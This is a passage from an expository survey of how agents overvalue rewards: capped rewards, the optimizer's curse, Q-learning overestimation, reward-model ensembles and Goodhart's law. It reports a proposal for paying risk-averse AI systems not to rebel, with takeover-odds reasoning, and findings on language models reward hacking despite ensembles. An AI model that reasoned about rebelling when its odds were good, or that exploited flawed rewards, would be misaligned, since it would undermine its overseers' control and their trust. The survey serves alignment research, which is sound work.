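Performance improved notably when Pihlakas and colleagues told the models that balancing the two stocks was beneficial. The models may therefore have failed partly because they didn't work out what diminishing returns implied, although many trials began with balanced choices. Even when told this, GPT-4o mini put everything into one stock from step 6 onwards in at least one trial. Newer and larger models may behave differently.

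### Capped rewards and the cost of certainty

When further units are worth nothing, a designer can cap the reward. An agent rewarded for each paperclip up to 100 gains nothing by making the 101st. The cap also removes the incentive to gamble on unlikely, very large outcomes. A 1% chance of a million paperclips has an expected reward of 10,000 without the cap but only 1 with it, compared with 100 for making 100 paperclips for certain.

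The agent can still put unlimited effort into making sure it reaches the cap. It may have miscounted the paperclips, or someone may take a few, so it has a reason to count again, make spares and guard the store. Suppose reaching the cap is worth 1 and each unit of effort halves the chance of failure, so the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ after n units. Ten units make success 99.9% likely. The twentieth adds less than a millionth to the expected reward, but an agent with no other use for its effort will spend it anyway.

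A set point doesn't remove the incentive to keep acquiring resources. An agent that must keep a room at 20 degrees has no reason to overheat it, but it does have a reason to acquire a backup generator, and then a second in case the first fails.

Language models sometimes use too much computation in a similar way. *SimulCost* (2026) tests how well they choose settings for physics simulations, where more precise settings take more computation. Experts who read the logs found that models sometimes reached an adequate result early but kept searching for the best one, despite instructions that every attempt added to the total computation. In other cases, models chose far finer resolutions than the task needed. But some models stopped too soon, accepting the first stable result and missing settings that took less computation, so the problem seems to be that models judge computation use poorly,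 not just that they favor precision.

One remedy is to penalize the agent for effort. If the penalty is 0.01 per unit in the example above, the agent stops after six units, with a 98.4% chance of success, because the seventh would add only 0.008. The penalty needn't be exact. If the designer sets it ten times too low, at 0.001, the agent stops after nine units. The remedy fails if the penalty leaves out resources the agent uses. An agent penalized only for using electricity may take up people's time instead, and some drastic actions, such as locking everyone out of the building, take little effort.

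Another remedy is to give no credit for raising the probability of success past a threshold. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* considers agents that maximise a function of expected utility, f(E(U)), instead of expected utility itself. Let U be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that E(U) is the probability of success, and let f level off at 0.95. Plans with a 95% and a 99.99% chance of success then both score 0.95. Capping U itself at 0.95 would not have this effect, because the 99.99% plan would still have the higher expected utility.

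The threshold removes the agent's reason to seek more certainty but doesn't forbid it. An agent that is indifferent between two plans may choose the extreme one. The designer could break ties in favour of the plan that takes the least effort, but this brings back the problem of measuring effort. Another option is to make f decrease above 0.95, but the agent would then have a reason to sabotage a plan that was too reliable. Whether a plan meets the threshold also depends on the agent's estimate of its chances, which may be wrong.

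A preference for certainty can also be useful. The research organisation Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems so that money, computing power and other resources have diminishing value for them. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The report recommends constant absolute risk aversion, for which a standard formula is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax),

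where x is the amount of resources and a sets how quickly their value levels off. If a is 0.02 per dollar, $40 is worth 0.55 and the gamble 0.43. No amount is worth more than 1, and $500 is already worth 0.99995.

The aim is for a small payment to be enough to stop a system with the wrong goals from rebelling. If a system valued resources linearly and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. If the value it places on resources levels off, a small payment is worth almost as much to it as the whole universe, so it will choose whichever it is more likely to get. Forethought suggests that about 10 cents a day could be enough. It also points out that the system would still maximise expected utility, unlike a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions.

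Forethought acknowledges that the payments would not deter a system whose rebellion was nearly certain to succeed. A system with a 99.9% chance of success would rebel even if it thought its developers were 99% likely to keep their promise. Critics add that the scheme might suppress failed rebellions by weaker systems, which could have served as warnings. Forethought answers that developers could also pay systems to reveal their wrong goals, which would provide a warning without the damage.

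## Choosing the option whose value is most overestimated

An agent can overvalue an object even if its desires, learning rule and reward function are all sound. This can happen when the agent estimates the values of several options, with estimates that are too high as often as too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That option probably ranked highest partly because the agent overestimated its value.

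Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each course of action open to an organisation. They define an option's true value as the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A $50,000 study yields only a rough estimate of that value. The estimate may still be unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option average out to zero.

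### Ten worthless options

Suppose that ten options are all worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

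Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the effect is general. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's excess averages zero, so the chosen option's excess averages at least zero.

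The effect weakens when the options really differ. The table shows what happens with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ:

| Gap (Δ) | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction, after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. The original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the curse shrinks more slowly as the gap between options grows than readers of that paper would have thought.

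Errors that all the options share do less damage. Two plans for developing an oil field may rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, both plans look too good, but the error doesn't make either look better than the other. Over many decisions the shared errors average out, because choosing the better-looking plan doesn't select for them.

An agent choosing among ten worthless options loses nothing by overestimating one of them, since no choice would have been better. If there is also an eleventh option that is certain to be worth 1, overestimation can lead the agent to pass it up. With independent standard normal errors, at least one of the ten estimates exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, and the agent then picks a worthless option and loses 1 unit of value.

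### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how much such options are usually worth. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

*Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse* applies the same formula to bidders, who tend to win an auction when they have overestimated the prize. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and with a prior mean of 0 the agent halves every estimate. If the true values of ten options have a variance of 1, and the errors do too, the highest estimate averages 2.18, but the option it belongs to is worth half that on average, 1.09.

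Halving every estimate keeps the ten options in the same order but changes how they compare with an option of known value. If some estimates are more precise than others, adjusting them can also change the order. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1. With a prior variance of 1, A's estimate shrinks to 0.6 and B's to 1, so the agent should choose B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) includes a proof that, if the prior is right, choosing by adjusted estimates never gives a lower true value on average than choosing by the raw ones.

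The correction depends on the agent assuming the right prior variance. An agent that wrongly assumed a prior variance of 9 would multiply its estimates by 0.9, so it would expect 1.96 from its choice and get 1.09. Even halving the estimates is too little for the ten worthless options, because their true values don't vary at all. An agent that halved them would still abandon the certain option about 21% of the time.

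Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get its prior. It could learn one from the estimates, using a hierarchical model. If ten estimates are no more scattered than their errors would make them, the true values are probably close together, and the model pulls the estimates almost all the way to their average. With only a few options, though, the scatter is a poor guide to how much the true values differ.

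*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes a little-cited 2007 paper that also used hierarchical models and offered a second solution, the parametric bootstrap. This method treats the estimates as true values, adds simulated errors, picks the highest result and records how far it exceeds the estimate it started from. The average excess over many simulations is the correction. For the ten worthless options, the correction would average about 1.09, leaving 0.45 of the original overestimate of 1.54. It falls short because the estimates are more spread out than the true values, which makes the simulated choice easier than the real one.

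Companies face the same problem when they launch the product versions that did best in trials, since the measured gains overstate the real ones. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) reports that a form of shrinkage reduced this bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the model's assumptions were substantially wrong.

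Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior estimate of how good options usually are. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option that can fall short of its estimate by the largest multiple of its usual error and still meet that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, option A can fall short by (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times its usual error and option B by (2 − 0.5)/1 = 1.5 times, so B is safer. With a minimum of 1.5, the figures are 0.75 and 0.5, so A is safer. The agent still has to decide what minimum to set.

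### The same error at every update

A decision analyst picks the highest estimate once. Q-learning, the method that the agents in the Snake experiment used, does so every time it updates a value. When an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in s′).

If the estimates for s′ contain errors, the highest estimate is probably too high. The agent includes it in the value it stores for the earlier action, and later updates build on that value.

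Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the effect can be. They assumed that errors from a neural network or similar approximation are spread evenly between −ε and ε. If the next state offers n equally good actions, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and an ε of 0.3, that is 0.2. The update multiplies this overestimate by γ. Under their assumptions, the average error added by a single update is largest when the actions are equally good.

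Repeated updates increase the overestimate. If a state has five actions that all lead straight back to it and bring no reward, its true value is 0. But if the estimates have new errors of this size at every update, the stored value b settles where b = γ(b + 0.2). With γ at 0.9, b is 1.8, six times the largest error that any one estimate can have. With γ at 0.99, it is 19.8. Unlike the drug's value in Redish's model, this value stops rising, because discounting removes part of the excess at each update.

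If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the right actions. But the excess is larger where many actions are about equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected more overestimation in navigation, where slightly different movements lead to nearly the same place, than in games, where a position usually has few good moves. An agent may therefore come to prefer a state because it offers many similar options, even if none of them is very good.

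Long tasks are especially vulnerable because the values of neighbouring states differ so little. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.98, each extra step away from the goal lowers the value by at most 0.02, and a slight overestimate can hide that difference. In a worst-case analysis, Thrun and Schwartz found that an agent with five actions would fail to learn a 60-step route unless ε was below 0.0094.

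They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal. With the best approximation method they tried, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the worse methods, the learnt values were often too high by 10 or more, which can't have come from the rewards alone because no reward in the task exceeded 1.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

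The bias arises because the same error both wins the comparison and sets the value. van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, published in 2010, separates the two. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and learns each from different experiences. At each step it picks one of them at random to update. To update Q₁, it finds the action a* that Q₁ ranks highest in the next state, then looks up that action's value in Q₂:

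Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + η[r + γQ₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)].

Among ten worthless actions, a* is probably one that Q₁ overestimates. Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other, so its estimate of a* averages 0 instead of 1.54. Data scientists similarly select a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another.

The double method can underestimate values instead. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and every estimate has an independent standard normal error. The ordinary method, which takes the higher of two estimates, gives 1.20 on average. The double method picks the better action 76% of the time, so it gives 0.76 on average. That is accurate for the agent's current choices, but it understates what the next state would be worth to an agent that chose correctly. Van Hasselt proves that the error eventually vanishes if the agent stores its estimates in a table and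 keeps trying every action.

Agents that use neural networks have no such guarantee, and two networks that learn from overlapping experience may make the same mistakes. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning and says it can last throughout training when agents build estimates on other imperfect estimates.

### Actions missing from the data

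An agent that acts in the world can correct an overestimate by trying the action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, such as logs of past medical treatments, and can't try anything. If the record doesn't contain an action, the agent has to extrapolate its value, and no evidence will correct a mistake. Each update uses the highest estimated value among the possible actions, so it favours actions whose extrapolated values are too high. The agent then carries the excess into its estimates for every state that leads to those actions.

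Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, deliberately lowers such estimates. While the agent learns to predict rewards and later values, it also pays a penalty for high estimates of the actions it would now choose, and receives a credit for high estimates of the actions in the data. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the result for each action is

estimate = usual target − strength × (share in the agent's policy / share in the data − 1).

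Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A is worth 1, and the agent estimates this correctly. B is worth 0.5, but the usual target for it is 1.5, so the agent's policy chooses B 80% of the time. With a strength of 0.1, the penalty lowers B's estimate by 0.1 × (0.8/0.1 − 1) = 0.7, to 0.8. It raises A's by about 0.08, to about 1.08, so the agent now prefers A.

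It would do the same if B really were worth 1.5. The penalty depends on how rarely an action appears in the data, and a rare action may be bad or just one nobody thought of. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a strong enough penalty, the estimated value of the agent's policy will not exceed its true value. This does not ensure that the agent finds the best policy.

### When the reward function is the estimate

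The methods so far assume that the rewards themselves are right. If they aren't, an agent can treat the reward function as another uncertain estimate. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse reward design. Their agent takes the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

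In one example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that must cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer has never thought about lava, and the test environment contains none. If the robot encounters lava after deployment and takes its reward function literally, it may walk across the lava because the function doesn't penalize it.

The robot using inverse reward design considers many possible true reward functions. It gives each one a probability by Bayes' rule:

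P(r given r̂) ∝ P(r̂ given r) × P(r).

P(r̂ given r) is the chance that the designer would have written r̂ if the true reward were r. It is high if a robot that followed r̂ in the original environment would have earned a lot of r. A true reward function that made dirt terrible would be unlikely, because r̂ sends the robot over dirt. But functions that differ only about lava explain the designer's choice equally well, because the original environment had no lava. The written function therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava's value as it was under its prior.

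A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the direct route over the lava would earn 16 if lava were harmless, and the detour earns 10. If the robot thinks lava is equally likely to add 50 or subtract 50, the direct route still averages 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot give more weight to the reward functions under which a route does badly. The direct route earns −34 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

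A worst case only makes sense if all candidates assign the same value to some baseline outcome, as in the definition of overstatement. Otherwise, adding a large constant to one candidate could keep it from ever supplying the worst case. The robot must also detect that lava is new, because it would have no reason to be uncertain if its sensors classified lava as red dirt.

### When several reward models agree

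A common way to estimate uncertainty in a reward function learnt from human judgements is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ only in their random starting points or the order of their data. The models should agree where the data determine the reward, but may disagree where they are extrapolating. The agent can then use a cautious summary of their scores, such as the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

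Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 7 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, but a cautious agent that compares lowest scores picks the first. In experiments by Thomas Coste and colleagues in 2023, cautious ways of combining scores nearly eliminated the harm from selecting the best-scoring of many outputs. The experiments used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, so they couldn't detect mistakes that it shared with the combined models.

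Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. If the people who judged the training examples preferred long answers regardless of quality, all three models may give a long, poor answer an 8, so its lowest score is also 8. In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes erred in the same way. Ensembles whose members were separately pretrained (pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training) did better than those whose members differed only in the later stage.

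Agreement among models can make their average score look more accurate than it is. Suppose each of five models has an error with two parts, one shared by all five and one of its own, each with a variance of 0.5. The models' disagreement reflects only their own parts. An observer who assumed that the errors were independent would therefore estimate the error variance of the average score as 0.5/5 = 0.1. The true figure is 0.6, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part. Adding a thousand more models would lower it only to about 0.5.

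The models share an error that raises one option above the others, and their agreement hides the error. This differs from the oil field case, where the options shared an error and the comparison between them didn't change.

### Discounting rewards by disagreement

Singha's method, uncertainty-aware reward discounting, adds a second source of doubt. It measures disagreement among five sets of value estimates, written σₘ, and disagreement among three annotators who score the rewards, written σₕ. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score

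J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average value estimate. The experiments use a λ of 2 and set α and β to 0.5, so the agent divides μ by 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action with an estimate of 4, a σₘ of 0.5 and a σₕ of 1 scores 1.6, and the agent prefers a certain 2.

The formula has two faults. If all the rewards in this example were ten times smaller, the uncertain action would score 0.4/1.15, or about 0.35, and the certain one 0.2, so the agent would reverse its choice even though only the scale of the rewards had changed. And if the estimate were −4 instead of 4, dividing by 2.5 would raise it to −1.6, so the agent would prefer the uncertain action to a certain −2. Singha proves that the score behaves well only when μ is positive.

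The paper also includes a proof that learning converges, but for a rule that discounts only the immediate reward and uses fixed discounts. The scoring formula discounts the whole value estimate, and σₘ changes as the agent learns.

The main tests use grids in which each step costs 0.1 and the goal gives 10. "Trap" squares appear to give 4, but the true reward penalises them. On a grid of 36 squares with one trap, an ordinary Q-learning agent was visiting the trap 16.2 times per episode by the end of training. The agent with discounting visited it about 0 times. Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

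| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotators' disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Full method | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty did little good until the agent acted on it. On the largest grid, with 100 squares and three traps, the full method visited the traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, against about 4,290 for a standard deep Q-learning agent, a reduction of 93.6%. Conservative Q-learning did no better, with about 4,367 visits. This is expected, because it corrects estimates for actions that are rare in the data, and these agents had visited the traps thousands of times and accurately estimated a reward signal that was itself wrong.

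The numbers have serious problems. Another table in the paper also reports visits on the 100-square grid in the last 100 episodes, but gives 10 for the full method and 141 for the baseline. On the small grid, the agent with discounting has a true return of −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Yet its observed return is 9.1, about what it would get by walking straight to a goal in the opposite corner. If the true and observed rewards differ only at the trap, an agent that avoids the trap should have the same return by both measures. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but the difference is 13.1. The reduction from the baseline's gap of 77.6 is then 83%, not the stated 95.9%.

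The simulated annotators also make the task much easier. According to the paper's appendix, each reports the true reward plus random noise, and the noisiest annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The annotators disagree most at the traps because Singha programmed them to. Their scores are also correct on average, so an agent could have avoided the traps just by averaging them. Real annotators who all fell for a trap would agree about it, and σₕ would be low where it most needed to be high. The experiments show that discounting works when disagreement is high where the reward is wrong, but they don't test that assumption, and the method depends on it.

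Singha also tried the method on two simulated walking robots. On one, ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting quirks of the physics simulator. The agent with discounting stayed near 110, and a separate agent trained to walk smoothly averaged 108. The similar totals suggest that the agent with discounting may have avoided those exploits, but an agent that was worse at earning reward could also score 110.

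### What caution costs

All these methods can make an agent avoid good options because it knows little about them. On Singha's largest grid, an agent that reached the goal even on the last of 80 steps would earn 2 points. The agent with discounting averaged 1.23, so it failed to reach the goal in at least some episodes. Singha reports that setting λ above 10 reduced exploration and lowered returns, and warns that the method may be poorly suited to scientific discovery.

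Discounting uncertain options loses the most value when the agent could easily have found out what they were worth. Suppose someone will eat 100 more meals out. Their usual restaurant is worth 5 per meal, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12. A person who plans for the worst never tries the new one and gets a total of 500. A person who tries it once, then keeps whichever is better, gets an average of 6 from the first meal and 8.5 from each of the others, for an average total of 847.5. Many learning algorithms therefore add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a discount. In Singha's comparison, a method with such a bonus assigned high rewards to the states where the reward signal had been distorted.

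The bonus works for restaurants because one bad meal is enough to correct the mistake and does little harm. The robot can't learn about lava that way, since the first attempt would destroy it. A bonus also can't correct a false reward signal, because an agent that visits a trap receives the same 4 points every time and only becomes more certain that it will receive them again.

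## When overvaluation becomes proxy failure

A trap square that always gives a reward of 4 is as overvalued on an agent's first visit as on its thousandth. Other proxies track the goal well until someone starts to optimise them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Overvaluation and Goodhart's law overlap, but each can occur without the other, although people often treat them as one problem.

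### A general theory of proxy failure

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and began paying rat catchers for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered anyone 1 cent per tail. Residents brought in thousands. Soon rats without tails were running through the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

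In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) use this episode to introduce a general theory of what they call proxy failure. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents, and the proxy is the output or property it judges them by. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents and the tails were the proxy. Neither regulators nor agents need minds. Peahens regulate peacocks by choosing mates, and an agent can be as passive as a video that a social media site promotes for its clicks.

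Regulators use proxies because they can rarely observe their goals directly. Nobody could count the rats under Hanoi, let alone measure how much each resident had reduced the rat population. Regulators also can't foresee every consequence of what they reward, and they need a single scale to rank options consistently.

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards failure arises when the regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is also complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. The bounty rewarded killing wild rats and farming tame ones equally, so people had a reason to do whichever was easier. John and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts become more likely as a system grows more complex, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

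Selection can produce the same result without any incentive to cheat. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and one observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13. The race for a teat seems to let the mother screen her young, with speed as a proxy for health. Newborns have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak newborn that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that has developed evenly. This excess growth can occur without any animal valuing strong forearms.

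The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. A company whose departments chase bad targets loses money and may go bankrupt, which limits how far its proxies can drift. A proxy may also inflate but remain informative. If every competitor doubles its spending on a display that buyers use to judge quality, the ranking stays the same, so the proxy hasn't failed, but the pursuit is excessive because the extra money is wasted.

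### Dopamine as a proxy for value

John and colleagues believe they are the first to describe a brain process in these terms. The goal is the person's fitness or well-being, and the regulator is the brain circuits that prioritise behaviours. The agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli, which compete for attention, energy and time. The proxy is the dopamine signal, together with the strengths of the connections it modifies.

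When a drug triggers this signal, the brain strengthens the connections that represent drug use, and drug use then gains priority over other behaviour. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and other activities lose value by comparison.

Like Redish's model, this account has an overvalued object and feedback that makes the overvaluation worse, but it is much less specific. Redish's equation predicts that blocking will fail, which experimenters could test. The proxy account has no equation, and its proponents say it is unclear what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like. The account groups addiction with other failures but doesn't help decide between rival models of how the drug's value becomes too high.

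A misleading signal in the brain can also be useful. The sweetener aspartame binds to the same receptors as sugar and tastes about 200 times as sweet, so sweetness no longer indicates energy. People who want to eat less sugar buy it for this reason. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation, because a person deliberately exploits the failure of a lower-level proxy. The sweet taste of a drink made with aspartame overstates its value to someone who is short of food, but not to someone on a diet.

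Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view the observer takes of the system. For example, Hanoi's rat farmers presumably thought the bounty worked well. But the choice of viewpoint only determines which true reward to use. Once an observer has specified that reward, whether pursuing the proxy reduces it is a factual question.

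Conflicting goals may explain why some proxies become less reliable with use and others don't. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It can mislead them, for instance after heavy news coverage of a plane crash, but it doesn't get worse with use. Memory doesn't benefit from a wrong answer, whereas Hanoi's residents were paid for every rat tail. In cases like Hanoi, it may therefore help more to align the parties' goals than to look for a better measure. But addiction shows that a proxy can fail without such a conflict, because neural representations have no goals of their own.

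Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that the same reward process selects both addictions and ordinary goals, but that addictive preferences are temporary. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to rewards that are close in time. In a common version, a reward's present value is its size divided by 1 plus the delay in days. Suppose a night of drinking is worth 5, and the good exam result that it would spoil is worth 10 and comes three days later. Ten days before that night, the drinking is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the exam result 10/14, or 0.71. On the night itself, the drinking is worth 5 and the exam result only 2.5, so the preference reverses. Another possible cause is an unanticipated burst of appetite.

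This test identifies overvaluation by comparing a person's preference with their own preferences at other times, so it needs no outside standard. But it misses any overvaluation that lasts. Someone who neglects their health for a drug all their life, and never wishes otherwise, has a stable goal in Ainslie's sense. Ainslie accepts that only the eventual harm to evolutionary fitness would distinguish this preference from a normal goal.

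*It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024) applies the neural account to consumer goods. Sacco argues that products designed to increase dopamine release make people overvalue whatever they associate with the products, and that many economists regard the resulting sales as a legitimate response to what consumers want. He would replace the assumption that people maximise utility with the assumption that they regulate their bodies' needs. The two assumptions may be more compatible than he suggests, because Keramati and Gutkin showed that an agent can do both if its reward is the reduction of a need.

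### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from its goal. Each leaves something overvalued:

| Variant | What goes wrong | What ends up overvalued |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, and selection favours lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse | The winning option, by chance |
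| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds | Extreme amounts or unusual cases |
| Causal | An action that raises the measure breaks its link with the goal | That action |
| Adversarial | Other parties respond to the measure in ways that suit themselves | Whatever they produce to satisfy it |

If a reward is accurate for the first glass of water but stays the same for the tenth, the failure is extremal. Holding a match under a thermometer to "warm" a room is a causal failure, and breeding rats to collect Hanoi's bounty on them is an adversarial one.

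A designer could in principle find an extremal or causal error by comparing the proxy with the true reward on outcomes that haven't occurred yet. This check would miss regressional error, because each option's estimate is right on average. Adversarial errors are hard to find because someone other than the designer invents the outcome.

John and colleagues describe the regressional and extremal variants as problems of inference, in which the relation between measure and goal stays fixed and the search moves to where that relation is weak. In the causal and adversarial variants, optimisation changes the relation. They argue that all four variants fit their theory once someone acts on the faulty inference.

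### Wrong weights and failing proxies

Goodhart's law describes a proxy that becomes less accurate as an agent optimises it, but a reward with the wrong weights needn't deteriorate. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between activities A and B. Each hour is truly worth 2 on A and 3 on B, but the proxy assigns 3 to A and 2 to B. Each hour that the agent moves from B to A raises the proxy reward by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Every such hour does the same harm, because the proxy overvalues A from the start and optimisation doesn't make it any less accurate.

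In the opposite case, a proxy overvalues nothing in advance but still fails under pressure. Suppose an employer tests many applicants, and each score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. On average, the test gives no applicant and no skill too much credit. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all applicants, but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because their scores are close together while their abilities still vary widely. Their scores also overstate their ability, averaging 3.8 standard deviations of ability above the mean when their actual ability averages 1.9.

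The employer should still hire the highest scorers, because nothing else in the data predicts ability better. As with the ten worthless options, the overestimate matters only if the employer has an alternative of known quality.

Hanoi's bounty combines the two problems. From the first day, it overvalued the tails of farmed rats, because killing a farmed rat did nothing to reduce the city's rat population. This had no effect while nobody farmed rats, and an official who compared the number of tails with the number of wild rats killed in the first week might have found a close match. The bounty then gave people a reason to produce the tails it overvalued.

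The difference affects what a designer should check. In the ten-hour example, a designer could find the error before training by comparing the weights with the true reward. In Hanoi, officials would have had to keep checking what the tails represented after the payments began.

### Why both rewards rise before they part

In the ten-hour example, the true reward falls from the first step because the agent is already busy. If the agent starts idle, the same wrong weights raise the true reward at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically.

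Picture a map on which each step east is an hour spent on A and each step north an hour spent on B. The agent can reach any point in a triangle bounded by the two axes and the line on which the hours add up to ten. The true reward rises fastest if the agent goes 2 steps east for every 3 north, and the proxy rises fastest if it goes 3 east for every 2 north. The angle between these directions is only about 23 degrees. An idle agent that follows the proxy therefore improves both rewards, until it reaches the line at 6 hours of A and 4 of B. From there it can raise the proxy only by moving along the line, exchanging B for A. That direction is about 101 degrees from the true one. Since this is more than a right angle, the true reward falls:

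| Stage | Hours on A | Hours on B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the limit | 6 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| Proxy at its highest | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The weights stay the same throughout, but the proxy looks reliable at first because the agent can increase both activities. The proxy's error begins to matter only when doing more of one activity means doing less of the other.

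In reinforcement learning, each point on the map records how often a policy takes each action in each state. The map has many dimensions and flat faces, like the triangle of time shares in Marklund and colleagues' three-state trap. A reward function is again a direction, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. An agent that always moves in the direction of steepest increase travels in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns and follows it. After each turn, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall. Real training algorithms only approximate this path.

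Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated tasks. In about 19% of them, the true reward dropped as the agent optimised the proxy harder. The figure depends on how the researchers generated the tasks and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. A proxy can also do harm without causing a drop, because an agent's true reward can rise throughout training and still end well below what the best policy would earn.

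### Failures that came with capability

An agent may need some skill before it can reach the states where the proxy reward and the true reward diverge. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine faulty proxies in traffic control, COVID-19 policy, blood glucose control, and an Atari game. They sorted the faults into three types: misweighting, as in the ten-hour example; ontological errors, which replace the aim with a different concept that seems to capture it; and errors of scope, which measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

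In one traffic task, a program controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted a short average journey time but used high average speed as the proxy, which is an ontological error. Agents with small neural networks let the car join, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road because joining would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. In an invented example, nineteen cars travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and one stationary car have an average speed of 95. If the stationary car merges and all twenty then travel at 90, every car arrives but the average speed is lower.

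Pan and colleagues made the agents more capable through changes such as larger networks and longer training. As capability rose, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Only one of the four misweighted proxies was among the five. These numbers are too small to rank the types of error, but the result fits the finding that wrong weights often leave the best choice unchanged.

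These agents were small, specialised networks, and the experiments now matter mainly as early evidence that a proxy can pass every test with a weak agent and still fail with a stronger one. The change can be sudden, possibly because the best policy lies at a corner of the map, as in the three-state trap. An agent that becomes able to reach a new corner may abandon its old behaviour altogether.

### What a proxy leaves out

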